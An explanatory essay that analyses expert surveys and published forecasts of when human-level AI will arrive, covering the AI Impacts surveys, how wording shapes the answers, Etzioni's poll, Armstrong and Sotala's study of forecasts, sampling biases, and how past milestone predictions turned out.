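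Each AI Impacts date is the year when the average of the respondents' forecasts reaches 50%, not the answer of the middle researcher. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 60%, 55% and 5%. Two of them think it more likely than not by then, but the average is 40%, so the group's date is later than 2045. A minority of firm sceptics can make the group's date many years later.

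### The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023

The date hardly moved between 2016, when it was 2061, and 2022, when it was 2060. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for 2022 and changed it after cleaning the data. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060 for newly contacted researchers. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, whose date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the match with 2060 may be partly luck.

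Then, in about fourteen months, the date fell to 2047. The one important change Grace and colleagues had made was to invite researchers from six publications and conferences instead of two, but they found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The HLMI question was the same. Researchers therefore most likely changed their minds, probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. That reason is inferred from the timing, since the survey did not ask people why their dates had changed.

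Opinion changed less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys than the 13-year move in the 50% date for HLMI, from 2060 to 2047, suggests. The date for a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The HLMI date moved so far partly because the forecast probability rises slowly over time. In 2022 the average forecast rose from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2060, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. On a straight line between those dates, the 2022 group gave about a one-third chance of HLMI by 2047, so a rise of up to 17 points was enough to move the 50% date by 13 years. The probability of automating every occupation rises even more slowly, so a small change of opinion moves that date further, and it fell by 48 years in the same period.

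Still, 17 points in fourteen months is a large shift for a group whose forecasts had barely changed in six years, and the forecast date then moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio describes the change since 2016 as a fall from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change of view.

### Every task or every occupation

In each survey, AI Impacts asked one randomly chosen group of respondents about HLMI and another about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

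| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be nearly the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers expect people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then leave it unused for generations. Probably few individuals hold that view, because no one had to give both dates. But 1,714 people answered the question about tasks in 2023 and 774 answered the question about occupations, and chance would not produce a 69-year difference between two random groups that large.

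Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. The question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations didn't. Before answering the question about occupations, people also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some people may also have imagined physical work more vividly, or dated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

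The examples may have mattered because researchers thought their own work was especially hard to automate. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, while they expected machines to match surgeons in 31 to 46 years. Yet they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task, including AI research, within only 45 years. In 2023 the jobs most often suggested as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics. By 2026 the AI Futures Project expected nearly the reverse, with an AI able to replace a company's AI researchers arriving before one that matches top experts at almost everything.

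A smaller change of wording also makes a large difference. Half the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The well-known date of 2047 is an equally weighted average of the two groups' answers, one near 2040 and the other near 2057. Nobody knows which group's answer is more accurate. Even the longer one was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, which is good evidence that the fall between the surveys was real.

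*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description when 2030 came. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being almost sure that it would not be the best description. LEAP's 2026 AGI question is also about the panel's future agreement, so it measures both what experts think will happen and what they think other experts will say.

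### What researchers thought of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked its respondents how likely they think it is that a version of I. J. Good's argument is broadly correct, without using the word "Singularity". In this version, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 12% of respondents chose "quite likely", meaning a chance above 80%, 17% chose "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". These percentages are often dated to 2017, when the paper appeared.

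Twice as many people strongly doubted the argument as strongly accepted it, but about half gave it at least an even chance, so the field did not regard the idea as absurd. It is easier to agree that a feedback loop "could" do something than to predict that it will, and respondents were more sceptical when asked for a forecast. They gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at everything by then. For 30 years after HLMI, the medians were 80% and 50%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents similarly gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and 75% within 30. The most cited authors in that survey gave 5% and 50%.

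The median answers about an explosion were almost the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. A growing belief in runaway improvement therefore doesn't seem to explain the earlier dates. Researchers expected HLMI sooner, but were about as unsure as before of what would follow it. Field and colleagues found something similar in 25 interviews in 2025. Interviewees mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI development, but their predictions diverged after that.

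In the 2023 survey, nearly 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the median researcher in the same survey gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and by the end of 2024 the median on the main question was 10%. Portfolio contrasts this with another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Many researchers evidently take the subject more seriously when asked about it than their ordinary conversation would suggest.

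### Etzioni's poll and the AAAI panel of 2025

Oren Etzioni, who headed Paul Allen's AI institute, wanted to show that experts did not share Bostrom's worries. He thought Müller and Bostrom's survey had relied too much on people at specialised conferences, and noted that only 29 of the 100 most cited authors they contacted had replied. In 2016 he polled the 193 AAAI fellows, established researchers honoured by the society, and 80 answered. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. One anonymous fellow called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat, and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents it was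 "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine six weeks later. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, so the answers couldn't show whether the fellows thought it dangerous. Someone who expected it in 30 years and was very worried would have answered "more than 25 years". The typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey would have chosen that answer too, having expected HLMI in about 2040 and superintelligence some time after it. Dafoe and Russell also said that Bostrom's case rested on arguments about controlling a superintelligent machine and didn't need a survey to support it.

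Etzioni's critics were right about what his poll could show. The result is still useful on the question he asked, because his respondents were senior, his response rate of 41% was higher than in any AI Impacts survey, and a quarter of them said superintelligence would never arrive. But the longest wait they could choose was "more than 25 years", so the answers don't give a median date.

People have misused the AAAI's 2025 survey in a similar way. A presidential panel on the future of AI research, led by Francesca Rossi of IBM, gathered 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from universities. Of these, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The panel did not ask for a date, so the 76% could include people who think AGI needs one more idea and expect that idea next year. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current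 approach, since training models to reason by trial and error was new at the time.

A poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 did ask both questions. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI. The poll is too small and informal to compare with the AI Impacts series.

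### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied published predictions in "How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To" (2012), using a Singularity Institute collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. They could extract a single date for human-level AI from 95 of them. More than a third of these dates were about 15 to 25 years after the person made the forecast. The pattern was the same for forecasts that had already failed and those whose dates had yet to arrive.

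In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that about twenty years is an attractive forecast because it is near enough for people to care, far enough for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible, and often beyond the forecaster's retirement. Selection probably explains part of the pattern too. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to write an article about it, so the long forecasts are missing from collections of published statements. The surveys support this explanation, because their respondents didn't choose the subject and, until 2022, gave 50% dates that were 27 to 50 years away. Those dates fell to 15 to 25 years away only in the surveys of 2023 and 2024.

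Sarma and colleagues ask whether the recent shortening of forecasts reflects real updating. A habit of always saying "about twenty years" can't explain the shortening, because the forecast would stay the same length while the predicted date moved later. But the habit might tempt researchers to stay at about twenty years from now on.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people place hopeful predictions at the latest date they could still live to see. The writer Kevin Kelly based the law on observations by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology just in time to use it themselves. Critics often apply the law to Ray Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the Singularity.

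Under the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own expected deaths, so a forecaster aged 30 would put it about fifty years away and one aged 60 only about twenty. Armstrong and Sotala estimated when each forecaster could expect to die, compared that year with the predicted date, and found that the predictions did not cluster just before the expected deaths. AI Impacts later found almost no relationship between forecasters' ages and how far away they put human-level AI. The law may describe a few people who hope to live for ever, but not AI forecasters in general.

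One of Armstrong and Sotala's other results was wrong. They had reported that experts' forecasts were no different from those of non-experts, and many people repeated this as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about the subject. In 2016 Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The column they had used apparently described how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one category. So a researcher who offered a detailed model would have counted as a non-expert, and a layman who relied on an expert's opinion could have counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

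AI Impacts corrected the collection, removed duplicates and sorted the forecasters by profession. In the new version, AGI researchers expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. The claim that expertise makes no difference had depended on the faulty column, but the clustering of forecasts around twenty years had not.

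### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Self-selection distorts published forecasts and can also affect surveys, since nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not reply. Grace has answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey. Her team keeps the invitation vague, describing the subject as "the future of AI progress", and pays respondents about $50 so that people with no strong interest will also take part. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how much the AI safety community could have influenced the result. Grace concedes that members of that community are probably more likely to reply, and that a few people refuse because they dislike the survey.

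Two known imbalances in the sample probably make the dates too late. People who did their first degree in Asia expect HLMI earlier, by 44 years compared with North Americans in 2016 and by 11 years compared with everyone else in 2023, but they replied at only 84% of the average rate. More seriously, researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think these companies are probably under-represented. Their staff have seen systems that outsiders have not, and many of them expect human-level AI soon.

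However, people who choose a career in AI are likely to be more hopeful about it than the average scientist. Sarma and colleagues cite this as a reason to suspect that surveys of the field give dates that are too early. It is hard to say how much this matters because the obvious comparison group, scientists who know as much about AI but chose not to work on it, hardly exists.

Survey respondents have weaker incentives than public figures. They answer in confidence, so their forecasts can't raise money for a company or damage their reputations. But they also have little reason to think hard. Most spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and the wording effects suggest that many have no settled opinion before they see the question.

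### Milestones that came early, and some that came late

Both the 2016 and 2023 surveys asked about specific tasks, and some of the predicted dates have now arrived. The 2016 respondents expected that by 2026 AI would write high-school essays that earn good grades. ChatGPT could do that at the end of 2022. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling book by 2049, while Zhang's respondents in 2019 gave the same chance by 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the 2016 forecast as 2059, but the 2016 survey's own paper has 2049.

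A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute shows the same error more exactly, because participants gave probabilities. Superforecasters, the people with the best general forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. The experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about once in twelve times, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on this question.

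Surveyed researchers underestimated how fast AI would learn to use language and solve mathematical problems, but some of their dates for physical work were too early. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, yet in 2023 researchers still listed laundry among the things to come in the next ten years. The 2016 respondents also expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027. Rodney Brooks correctly predicted that progress in robots would be slow.

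Scoring forecasts for the full list of tasks is difficult because Grace's team kept all the 2016 tasks in later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. Some respondents may therefore have been predicting future dates for tasks AI could already do. The 2023 respondents put publishable proofs of new theorems 22 years away and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years away. Both forecasts now look too late, given the AI mathematics that Jack Clark cited in October 2026 and the automated research that METR examined a month later, but neither is evidence that AI can do these tasks reliably.

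The forecasters also disagree too much for many of them to be right. LEAP asked experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date of HLMI. Averages of many such guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out, but they won't if nearly everyone underestimates the same technology.

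### Surveys and famous researchers in the same years

| Survey | Its 50% date | Well-known researchers at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2022 | Good: ultraintelligent machine in about 1994; McCarthy: 5 to 500 years |
| 2012–13 | 2040 | Legg: 2028 |
| 2016 | 2061 | Hinton: no sooner than 2070 |
| 2019 | 2060 | Ford's 18 interviewees in 2018: about 2093 |
| 2023 | 2047 | Hinton and Bengio: about 2028 to 2043 |
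| 2024 | 2042 | LeCun: several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer |
| 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Hassabis: 2028 or 2029; Sutskever in 2025: 2030 to 2045 |

Michie's poll shows that ordinary computer scientists were less optimistic than Good or the "able and respected scientists" who wrote to Lighthill in the same year. This supports Muehlhauser's finding that people judge the early field by a few much-quoted forecasts.

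In the 2010s, by contrast, Hinton and most of the people Martin Ford interviewed expected human-level AI later than survey respondents did. The gap was about three decades for Ford's interviewees. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted the date a researcher gave, so fame alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The round numbers that Ford's small group chose may explain part of it.

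Since 2023 the best-known researchers have expected human-level AI sooner than survey respondents have. Hinton's and Bengio's range ended in 2043, four years before the 2023 survey's date of 2047. Even Yann LeCun's estimate in October 2024 was shorter than the 18 years in AI Impacts' survey two months later, though he added that it could easily take much longer. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

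Part of this gap comes from definitions, because HLMI includes physical tasks and low cost, and Legg's minimal AGI requires neither. Some of it may be sales talk, although Hinton had left Google and Bengio worked at a university. Timing also matters, because AI Impacts published its latest answers 21 months after collecting them. Those respondents had seen OpenAI's o1 but not the coding agents of 2025 or METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so their date of 2042 may no longer reflect what the field expects.
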